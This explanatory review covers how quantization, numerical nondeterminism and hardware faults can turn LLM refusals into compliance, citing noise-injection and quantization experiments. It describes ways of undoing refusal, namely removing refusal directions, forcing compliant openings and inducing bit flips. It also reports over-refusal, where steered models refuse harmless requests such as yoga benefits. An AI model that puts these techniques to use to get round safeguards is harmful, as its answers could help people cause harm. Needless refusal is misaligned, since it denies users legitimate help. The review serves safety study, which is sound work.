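# Hardware faults, numerical nondeterminism and quantization error as threats to AI safety behavior

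## What happens between a prompt and a refusal, and what can disturb it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time. Companies train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a burglary. Each refusal results from a very long calculation, done with rounded numbers, in an order that can vary, on chips that occasionally make errors. The same model can therefore, in principle, refuse a request one time and comply with it another. Research on the problem draws on computer arithmetic, hardware reliability and security, and AI safety testing.

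### From prompt to token

Suppose a user types "How do I get past the alarm on my neighbour's house?" Software first splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list has about 160,000 entries in *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model (anyone can download its files) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each token becomes a vector, a row of several thousand numbers, and the vectors pass through a series of layers, 93 in this model. Each layer multiplies the vectors by weights, which are numbers set during training, and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The intermediate results, called activations, exist only for the request in progress, while the weights stay the same between requests.

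Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Each weight used requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 200 billion operations, nearly all of which involve rounding.

After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication yields the logits, a score for every token on the list. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, write the logits at step t as zₜ, a function of the prompt and of all the tokens produced so far. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest score:

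yₜ = argmaxᵥ zₜ(v)

The alternative is sampling. The software turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random, with

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σᵤ exp(z(u)/T)

where T is the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the probability gathers on the top-scoring token, which is why engineers also call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

For the burglar's question, the two highest-scoring tokens might be "I", as in "I can't help with that", and "Sure". If "I" scores 21.4 and "Sure" scores 18.9, greedy decoding picks "I". The gap of 2.5 is called the logit margin, and an error has to reverse this gap to make "Sure" win. The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a token that marks the end.

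A model generates each token from the ones before it, so one changed token can change the rest of the answer. Du and colleagues ran a small model in two number formats on 100 school mathematics problems, and 59 of the answers differed, 24 of them in length. Models answer harmful requests by the same token-by-token process, although this test used mathematics problems.

Greedy decoding should in theory give the same output every time, but *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that the output can change when the number or type of chips changes. Experimenters still prefer greedy decoding for studying small disturbances because, under sampling, a prompt near the refusal boundary can draw a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next even without any disturbance.

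### What safety training adds

In its first round of training, a model learns to continue text of all kinds, including harmful text. Developers then train it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding responses that human or automated raters prefer. This further training adjusts the weights so that, after a harmful request, tokens that begin a refusal score higher than tokens that begin an answer.

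A model produces a refusal through the same multiplications it would use to write a cake recipe, rather than through a separate safety mechanism, although earlier research suggests that much of the refusal behavior depends on a small set of directions in the model's activations. Some services add a second model to screen requests or answers, but it is also a neural network and runs on the same kind of arithmetic.

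### How researchers score refusals

Studies in this area often report two rates. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share that get a harmful answer, as judged by a stated classifier. The two need not add up to 100%, since an evasive or garbled answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful.

The simplest way to identify refusals is to search answers for stock phrases such as "I can't help". Most large evaluations use another language model as a judge, and people check a sample. Answers can also fall between refusal and full compliance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people grade answers on five levels: explicit refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations, and full compliance. It counted the third level and above as harmful.

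Four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance when measured against those human grades. The sample partly explains this result. People graded 6,642 answers that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, nearly all of them responses to adversarial attacks or repeated attempts. The human graders found 1,437 of these answers harmful. The sample left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the result concerns hard cases and should not be read as the error rate on an ordinary test set.

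The errors are smaller on broader samples, and their direction varies between studies. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take speech as input, compared a judge with human labels on 500 answers. The judge marked 43 safe answers as unsafe and missed 3 unsafe ones. All 43 opened with a clear refusal and then discussed the dangerous topic harmlessly. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge mostly made the opposite error, missing harm in 26 of 270 answers. Comparing attack success rates across studies is therefore unreliable.

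Studies of numerical disturbances avoid some of this trouble by comparing a model with itself. They run the same prompt under two conditions and count refusal flips, meaning changes from refusing to complying or the reverse. If the two responses are identical, a consistent scorer gives both the same label, so even a wrong label doesn't create a false flip. False flips can still occur when the wording changes but the substance does not. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) reviewed 63 candidate flips by hand and found that 17 were genuine and 46 were scoring artefacts, such as a refusal in slightly different words. Only one person did the review, so the split is approximate, but counting all 63 would have overstated the effect almost fourfold.

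### How a computer stores the numbers

Weights, activations and logits are mostly floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Each has three parts. The sign is one bit. The exponent sets the size, as a power of two, and the mantissa supplies the digits:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × 1.mantissa

The bias is a constant that lets the exponent field represent small numbers as well as large ones. The number 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², and a format with three mantissa bits can hold it exactly because 0.625 is 0.101 in binary. The next number it can hold is 7, so 6.6 rounds to 6.5.

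Floating-point formats differ in how they divide a limited number of bits between the exponent, where more bits give a greater range, and the mantissa, where more bits give finer spacing. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes the layouts of the wider formats, and *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) defines the two 8-bit formats.

| Format | Bits | Sign / exponent / mantissa | Range | Spacing just above 1 |
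|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | about ±3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | ±65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | about ±3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 1 / 4 / 3 | ±448 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 1 / 5 / 2 | ±57,344 | 0.25 |
| INT4 | 4 | none: a whole number | −8 to 7 | 1, before scaling |

In a floating-point format, the gap between adjacent values grows with the size of the number. Near E4M3's upper limit of 448, adjacent values are 32 apart. INT4 has just sixteen evenly spaced values, which software multiplies by a separately stored scale factor to match the range of the original weights.

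Yuan and colleagues illustrate the effect of the spacing with the number 1.00012. FP32 stores it with an error of about 0.00000004, while FP16 and BF16 both round it to exactly 1.

Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. In FP16, as Badash and colleagues show, (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 equals 1, while 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) equals 0, although the two sums are equal in exact arithmetic. FP16 cannot represent −65,503, so −65,504 + 1 rounds back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

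The layout also determines how much a single wrong bit changes a value. In BF16, changing the last mantissa bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, while changing the first exponent bit gives a number near 10³⁸. INT4 has no exponent, but *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a study of faults in small embedded models, points out that one flipped bit can move a 4-bit weight across a substantial part of its range.

Operators accept coarse formats because memory is expensive. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), the weights of Llama-3.1-70B, a 70-billion-weight model from Meta, take up 140 gigabytes in BF16 and need at least two 80-gigabyte chips. In INT4 they take up 35 gigabytes and fit on one. Low precision is now common. Many of the open-weight releases in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) are FP8 files, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which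 mixes FP8 with a 4-bit floating-point format, needs about four and a half bits per weight. Kimi K3 uses 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and its developer trained it to account for that rounding, whereas most older models were rounded after training.

### The inference stack

The inference stack is everything that runs a trained model for users. Its layers are the weight format, the serving software, the low-level kernels, the settings and the hardware.

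Serving software loads the weights, receives requests and groups them into batches, so that many people can share one copy of the model. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) calls the open-source serving program vLLM the de facto industry standard. Majidi, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving*, found it the most visible framework in open-source projects, though their survey did not cover the private systems behind commercial chatbots.

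Kernels are the routines that perform a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the chip. Engineers often replace them for speed. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) describes a tool that lets them substitute a new kernel inside vLLM or its rival SGLang without changing the surrounding code. The arithmetic may then differ even though the model's name and weights stay the same.

The settings include the temperature, the maximum length and the numerical precision. They can differ within one service. Du and colleagues note that an operator may run the same model in BF16 on one machine and FP16 on another only because of a library's defaults.

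The chips and their memory are at the bottom of the stack, and they limit the choice of number format. According to *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's A100 has no circuits for FP8 matrix multiplication, its H100 has them, and its B100 adds 4-bit floating point. Two chips can also give different results in the same format. Badash and colleagues ran a four-term FP16 calculation whose true answer is 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020, while an L40S, another NVIDIA chip, returned 0.

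A full description of a stack is therefore quite long. For one of his experiments, Kadadekar lists vLLM 0.19.1, its underlying libraries PyTorch 2.10.0 and Triton 3.6.0, FP16 weights, temperature 0, a limit of 2,048 tokens and an NVIDIA H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Without such a list, readers can't tell which system produced a refusal rate.

### Four disturbances

Four kinds of error can enter this stack.

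| Disturbance | What changes | Does it persist? | Does anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization error | Weights, and sometimes activations, move to the nearest value in a coarser format | Yes, for as long as the operator uses that format | The operator intends the rounding, but usually no change in refusals |
| Numerical nondeterminism | The order of the arithmetic, and with it the last digits of activations and logits; the weights stay intact | No, it can vary from one request to the next | No, it is a by-product of fast serving |
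| Random faults | A stored or computed bit takes the wrong value, through radiation, wear or a defective chip | In stored weights, until someone reloads or corrects them; in a calculation, only for that request, unless a defective chip repeats the error | No |
| Induced faults | An attacker causes bits to flip, for example in the memory that holds the weights | As for random faults | Yes |

How long a disturbance lasts affects whether a safety test can catch it. Quantization error is always present in a quantized model, so a test of that model includes it. Numerical nondeterminism may not show up in a single run but appear when the server is busier. A hardware fault can occur after a model has passed every test, although error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra stored bits to let memory repair a single wrong bit, removes many such errors.

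For each disturbance, one can ask whether it can change a refusal at all and how often it does. A single prompt with a verified refusal flip is enough to show that it can. Determining how often requires measuring the share of harmful requests that flip under a stated pair of conditions and, for faults, also the rate at which the faults occur. An error that would completely undo a model's safety training may still matter little in practice if it occurs once in a thousand years of operation, unless someone can cause it deliberately.

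## How small a disturbance can turn a refusal into compliance?

Suppose that after a harmful request the top-scoring token, R, would open a refusal and the runner-up, C, would open a compliant answer, with a logit margin of

m = z(R) − z(C)

A disturbance changes the two scores by e(R) and e(C). Under greedy decoding, the software picks C instead of R only if

e(C) − e(R) > m

An error that raises every logit by 2 changes nothing, but one that raises C by 0.2 and lowers R by 0.2 puts C ahead if R led by less than 0.4. If no logit moves by more than b, no margin above 2b can be reversed. For the whole token list, Du and colleagues state that the top token changes when some competitor gains more on it than the original gap between them.

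In a hypothetical case, R's logit is 0.3 higher than C's, and every other token has negligible probability. The table shows the effect of disturbances that favor C.

| Disturbance to the score difference | Remaining margin | Greedy decoding | Chance of R when sampling at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | R | 57.4% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | R | 55.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | R | 51.2% |
| 0.40 | −0.10 | C | 47.5% |

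Suppose a model is choosing between a refusal token R and a compliance token C, and R's logit is higher by a margin m of 0.3. Greedy decoding picks R until a disturbance reduces the margin by more than 0.3, and then it picks C. Under sampling at temperature T, the probability of R changes smoothly, following 1/(1 + exp(−m/T)). The slope of this curve is at most 1/(4T), so at temperature 1 a disturbance of 0.1 logits changes the probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. But C already has a 43% chance of being sampled without any disturbance. With a margin of 5 logits, that chance is 0.67%, and a disturbance of 0.1 raises it to 0.74%.

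### How wide the margins are

Rounding differences are usually small next to these margins. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how far the margins of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, moved when a text ran in a batch with others instead of alone. In FP16, 62 of 32,640 token choices flipped, all at margins below 0.05. In a comparison of number formats, 99.9% of the shifts were no larger than 0.047 in FP16 and 0.375 in BF16. A margin of 0.3 would therefore withstand nearly all the FP16 shifts but not the largest BF16 ones. The texts were ordinary prose, so the study did not test whether refusals flip.

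Du and colleagues found the same dependence on the margin when they compared BF16 with FP16. Changing the format typically moved a logit by about 0.026. On the 59 mathematics problems where the answers diverged, the median margin at the point of divergence was about 0.00001, and 30 were exact ties. On matched problems where the answers agreed, the median was about 5.9. The error accumulated in the model's layers did not distinguish the two groups.

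On plainly harmful requests, safety-trained models tend to be far from the boundary between refusing and complying. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) compared three model families before and after alignment training on 520 such requests. Training widened the gap between refusing tokens such as "Sorry" and affirmative ones such as "Certainly" by an average of 5.0, 11.4 and 11.6 logits. After training, the top-scoring first token was a refusing token for 92.1% to 98.8% of the requests. A disturbance of 0.026 logits is about half a percent of the smallest average shift. However, some requests may still have narrow margins that the averages don't show.

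Sampling suggests which requests those are. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using four temperatures and five random seeds at each. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label, which was true of 89% of the copyright requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Requests with obvious danger words such as "bomb" tended to be more stable. Larsen did not record margins, but narrow margins on ambiguous requests would produce this pattern.

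Even at temperature 0, labels changed for 4.9% to 12.0% of the requests. Larsen attributes this partly to numerical nondeterminism and partly to the judge, which accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes in one model. These figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often numerical nondeterminism alone changes a refusal.

Quantization can disturb logits much more than a change in the order of addition. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a model with 4-bit weights disagreed with the unquantized version on 42.8% of tokens, and that one that stored its attention data in 8 bits disagreed on about 40%. The proposed explanation is that in mathematics and code, the top token typically leads the next by only 1 to 3 logits. Once a disturbance reaches that size, whatever its source, about half of the contested tokens flip and the disagreement levels off. This hypothesis concerns mathematics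 and code, where many tokens have close alternatives. The opening of a refusal may have fewer.

### What one changed token does to the answer

A flipped token changes whether the model refuses only if the rest of the answer follows the new token. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed how strongly an answer's opening can steer the rest. They gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B without safety training, and 68.6% of the answers were harmful. When they made each answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1%. The weights were unchanged, but the model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin that way go on to decline.

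Forcing a compliant opening can also make a safety-trained model give a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues made such models begin with the opening tokens of harmful answers, and as these openings got longer, the rate of harmful answers rose from almost zero to more than 50%. They traced this weakness to safety training, because human-written examples hardly ever start to comply and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal receives almost no correction for what it would write after a compliant opening. When they compared token probabilities before and after safety training, most of the difference was in the first few tokens.

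A numerical error is a milder disturbance because it changes one token rather than several. The new token may also begin another refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and an error that switches one opening to the other still leaves the user with a refusal.

A model that initially leans toward compliance can still refuse. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tracked the scores of complying and refusing words through 720 answers from four models under attack. The average balance between these scores over the first five tokens predicted the outcome moderately well, with an AUC of 0.771, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in 40.0% of the failed attacks, the balance favored compliance before the first token and then shifted to refusal during the answer. The same shift occurred in 7.7% of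 the successful attacks.

Newer training methods try to make such recoveries more common. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did at positions 20 to 100 of the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs that an answer is harmful grow stronger as the harmful answer gets longer, but show clearly only at the special tokens that introduce the assistant's turn. The 2024 results may therefore overstate how much a single wrong token would affect a model trained in these ways.

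The flip condition works in both directions, so if C leads by 0.3, a disturbance of the same size can produce a refusal. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) gives an example from Huginn-3.5B, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. When asked to help with a scam, the model produced what looked like a copied Reddit moderation notice. With noise added, some of its answers became proper refusals.

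On a safety test, however, flips in both directions do not cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and complies with the other 50, and that a disturbance flips 2% of the refusals and 2% of the compliant answers. The model then loses 19 refusals and gains 1. The attack success rate rises even though both kinds of answer flip at the same rate, because a model that nearly always refuses has more refusals to lose.

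### Where refusal sits in the model

To find what refusal depends on in a model's activations, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 chat models. At a chosen layer and token position, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

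The result is a vector r, the refusal direction. Removing the component along r from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Later work has corrected the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Typical pairs of these directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The 11 kinds still shared a core of internal features, and steering along any of the directions affected refusals in much the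 same way.

A random error is less likely to upset refusal than a deliberate push of the same length along r, because most of the error lies in other directions. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random error's component along any one fixed direction is typically only 1/√4096, or 1/64, of its total length. Rounding errors are not perfectly random, so the factor of 64 is only a guide.

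Large random disturbances can still make a model comply with harmful requests. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering activations in a random direction raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Experimenters choose the strength of this steering, and it can be far greater than any rounding error.

The weights that produce refusals are also unevenly distributed. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They tested two pairs of models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on requests that the trained model refused and the other answered.

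In the larger test, on one of the pairs, copying all the MLP weights led to refusals of 61 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 8 when all the attention weights were copied. Copying the MLP weights also carried over excessive caution, with refusals of 33 of 100 harmless requests. Those requests came from a set that the trained model had refused, so the 33% doesn't represent harmless requests in general. The larger effect of the MLP weights may come partly from the number copied, since MLPs hold several times as many weights as attention does in models of this type.

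Zong and colleagues then copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers. The block covering layers 8 to 11 ranked first in all six of their searches for the most useful block, but copying it alone restored only 13 of 100 refusals. Copying six blocks restored 64, and adding the seventh reduced the number to 61. This suggests that one block matters most to refusal in these models, but that refusal also depends on how the blocks work together, so the effect of damage to several layers can't be predicted by adding up the effects of damage to each.

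### What happens when researchers add noise

Noise experiments test fragility more directly. In *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues disturbed Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model from Meta, by quantizing it or by adding random noise to all its weights or to its activations. They cite *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz, 2025) as evidence that noise in intermediate activations can weaken refusals.

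Liu and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and measured attack success in three ways: with HarmBench's own classifier, with Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and by counting every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. They measured general ability by perplexity and by average accuracy on 11 tasks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each next token of a text, so lower is better.

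| Condition | Attack success: HarmBench | Attack success: Llama Guard 3 | Attack success: no refusal phrase | Perplexity | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% | 8.28 | 67.8% |
| W4A16 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% | 9.03 | 65.3% |
| W4A4 | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% | 13.86 | 56.0% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% | 10.43 | 64.9% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1.5 | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% | 13.89 | 62.3% |
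| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% | 20.75 | 59.9% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.05 | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% | 9.58 | 65.0% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.08 | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% | 12.32 | 60.6% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% | 15.90 | 56.9% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.12 | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% | 22.33 | 51.8% |

W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both. The scale α measures noise relative to the usual spread of the activations, so at α = 0.05 the noise is 5% as large as that spread. The paper gives no unit for σ. It must be a multiple of some smaller unit, because most weights in such a model are well below 0.1 in size and noise of size 1 would break the model completely. Readers can therefore see a trend in the weight-noise rows but can't convert them into a physical amount of error.

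Every disturbance raised all three attack success rates and reduced general ability. At the highest activation noise, HarmBench's classifier found slightly fewer harmful answers than at α = 0.10, while Llama Guard 3 flagged far more and refusal phrases became rarer. Garbled text would explain this, since it contains no refusal but is little help to someone planning a crime.

Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the other model that Liu and colleagues tested, is an extreme case. Its perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232 in W4A4, which means that it no longer produced sensible language. Attack success was 100% by the refusal-phrase measure, 72.3% by Llama Guard 3 and 0% by HarmBench's classifier. A study that used only the refusal-phrase measure would have reported a complete loss of safety, even though the model could no longer answer anything.

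Milder disturbances also affected Qwen2 less than Llama-3. Qwen2's HarmBench compliance rate was 29.7% without any disturbance, 27.7% with W4A16 quantization, and 30.4% with activation noise at α = 0.10. Qwen2 complied more often than Llama-3 to begin with, so it had fewer refusals that could turn into compliance.

### Training for a wider margin of safety

Liu and colleagues also tried to make refusals sturdier. Ordinary training calculates how the loss, a measure of the model's errors, changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Zeroth-order training estimates this by trial. It nudges all the weights θ by a small random amount βv, then by the opposite amount, and compares the losses f:

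g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v

It then moves the weights in the direction opposite to g. Averaged over many random nudges, this reduces the loss in a neighborhood around the weights, not just at one point. A model whose loss stays low across a wide neighborhood should keep refusing after a small shift in its weights, but one whose loss rises steeply nearby may not.

The full recipe has 100 steps of ordinary safety training, a search for the layers where noise and quantization do the most harm, and 10 zeroth-order steps on those layers. The table gives the HarmBench attack success rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at each stage.

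| Condition | Original | After ordinary safety training | After zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| W4A16 | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| W4A4 | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.08 | 20.3% | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the additional ordinary training. The zeroth-order steps added at most 2.4 percentage points on this measure. The reported rates are consistent with a test set of 300 requests. If that was its size, the W4A4 gain was only 7 fewer harmful answers, which could be due to chance. With Llama Guard 3, the gain in the same condition was larger, with the rate falling from 25.0% to 17.7%.

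The choice of layers had mixed effects. Applying zeroth-order steps to all layers did better under W4A16, at 6.7%, and worse under W4A4, at 14.0%. On Qwen2, the all-layer version helped somewhat against the strongest activation noise and hardly at all against weight noise. Liu and colleagues also prove that one such step makes the model more robust on average, but the proof assumes that ordinary training has reached a point where the loss is flat, which 100 steps do not guarantee. Still, the method takes little extra time, adding 152 seconds to a training run of 1,147 seconds.

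### From noise to a real inference stack

These results alone do not show that refusals are fragile on a working server. Noise that damages everything a model has learned will damage refusals too. To show that refusal is especially fragile, an experiment must show that refusals fail before other abilities do.

W4A16 quantization lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's task accuracy by 2.5 points and raised its HarmBench rate by 10.3 points. The mildest weight noise and activation noise lowered accuracy by about as much, 2.9 and 2.8 points, but raised the HarmBench rate by only 4.0 and 3.5 points. Quantization therefore seems to have affected this model's refusals beyond what its general loss of ability would explain. Qwen2 lost 2.2 points of accuracy under W4A16 but its refusals did not weaken, so the effect appeared in only one of the study's two models.

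The size of the noise also makes these results harder to apply to rounding error. Rounding a number to BF16 changes it by at most about 0.4%, and rounding to FP16 by at most about 0.05%. The weakest activation noise was 5% of the activations' spread, more than ten times the BF16 limit. This comparison is rough because rounding errors accumulate over billions of operations. Comparing the resulting changes in the logits would be better, but Liu and colleagues do not report them.

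The errors also differ in distribution. Liu and colleagues drew their noise from a normal distribution, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that about half of the batch-related shifts in FP16 and BF16 were exactly zero and the rest fell on a coarse grid. When they repeated a run in an identical setup, they got identical results. For a request with a margin of several logits, such shifts would not change the outcome, however often the user asked.

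The two quantization rows need no such conversion, because operators run models with 4-bit weights in practice. These rows are direct evidence about one model in those formats, regardless of what the noise rows imply about smaller errors.

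## Does quantization weaken refusal?

Some quantized models answer harmful requests that the originals refuse, while others refuse as often as before. In the noise study, 4-bit weights weakened refusals in Llama-3-8B but not in Qwen2-7B. Results vary similarly across other models and formats, partly because of how the software rounds.

### How rounding works

Quantization software handles weights in groups. For each group it chooses a scale s, divides every weight w by s, and stores the nearest whole number q. When the model runs, a kernel multiplies q by s to recover an approximate weight ŵ:

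q = round(w / s)

ŵ = s × q

Rounding moves w/s by at most 1/2, so ŵ differs from w by at most s/2, as long as no weight falls outside the format's range.

Suppose a group contains the weights 0.12, −0.50, 0.03 and 0.70. A signed 4-bit integer can go up to 7, so a scale of 0.70/7 = 0.1 fits the largest weight exactly. Rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.1 then changes it by at most 0.03. If the group also contains an outlier of 7.0, the scale has to rise to 1, and most of the small weights round to zero.

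| Original | Stored, s = 0.1 | Restored | Stored, s = 1 | Restored | Restored from FP8, with the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.117 |
| −0.50 | −5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.500 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.029 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.688 |
| 7.00 | not in group | not in group | 7 | 7 | 7.000 |

With s = 1, the weight −0.50 is halfway between two steps, and most software rounds such ties to the even number, here 0. If each of the four small weights multiplies an activation of 1, the products should sum to 0.35. After quantization, they sum to 0.30 without the outlier and 1.00 with it.

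Smaller groups help because each outlier reduces the precision of fewer other values, but every group needs its own stored scale. NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format from NVIDIA, stores one 8-bit scale for every 16 values, which raises the total to about 4.5 bits per weight.

Outliers cause far less error in FP8 because its steps get smaller near zero. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the FP8 version of Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights. The scale for each row of weights is the row's largest absolute value divided by 448, the largest value in the E4M3 range. The last column of the table applies this rule to the five weights above, and every result is within 3% of the original.

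### GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF

Rounding each weight to the nearest step doesn't account for how the weight affects the layer's output. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used 4-bit methods, are designed to preserve that output. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to cancel some of the error. Before rounding, AWQ scales up the weights that multiply the largest activations so that they lose less precision, and it scales the matching activations down by the same factor.

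Both methods need calibration data, which are sample texts that the software runs through the model to measure the size of its activations. These texts determine which errors the method reduces most. Ordinary calibration sets contain few harmful requests, so the procedure does not specifically protect refusals.

GGUF is a file format rather than a rounding method. People use it mainly with llama.cpp, a program for running models on laptops and other small machines. Its common "k-quant" variants store weights in small blocks with separate scales and can give some layers more bits than others. In a name such as Q4_K_M, the digit is the approximate number of bits per weight. The basic conversion needs no calibration data.

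### Why activations are harder to quantize

Software can spend hours finding good scales for weights, but activations change with every token, so it must either compute their scales during each calculation, as Beam's FP8 version does, or fix the scales in advance and risk later values being too large for them. Activations also have the outlier problem, because a few channels (positions in the activation vector) tend to have much larger values than the rest.

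Many methods reduce these outliers before rounding. In a layer that multiplies weights W by activations X, they insert a matrix T and its inverse:

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

Scaling or rotating the activations, with a compensating change to the weights, leaves their product unchanged in exact arithmetic. For example, if an activation of 50 is multiplied by a weight of 0.1, the software can divide the activation by 10 and multiply the weight by 10. The result is still 5, but the activation stands out less. SmoothQuant uses this kind of scaling, and QuaRot uses rotations that spread an outlier over many channels.

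The gain can be large. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights and activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat to 4 bits. Plain rounding raised perplexity from 6.9 to 868, while OSTQuant, which learns scalings and rotations, kept it at 7.3. But these methods can also fail. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), SmoothQuant made 99.8% of Gemma-7B's answers invalid.

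### The first safety tests

Early results conflicted. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) reviews the studies from 2024. Li and colleagues found no clear link between quantization and resistance to adversarial prompts. Belkhiter and colleagues found that quantized models resisted complex jailbreaks better than the originals. Jin and colleagues saw little change in social bias but a large loss of truthfulness at 2 bits.

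Most of these studies used multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model can pick out the safe answer. Kharinaev and colleagues show that such tests can reveal little about refusal. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with an "abliterated" version, whose refusal directions had been removed. Both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, but human raters judged 90.6% of the original's written answers safe and 58.7% of the altered version's.

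### An audit of 51 combinations

Operators who compress a model usually check first whether its answers are still good, and may then skip the safety tests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format. They cover six models with 1 to 7 billion weights, seven GGUF precision levels, and 11 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) in 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ.

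Kadadekar measured quality by comparing answers with reference texts and by scoring their coherence. The safety tests covered refusals, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. A combination in which refusals fell by at least 10 points counted as "hidden-danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 points, and as "near-hidden-danger" if quality fell by more than 2 but no more than 5. Nine combinations were hidden-danger and one was near-hidden-danger. The quality figures below are changes in BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference.

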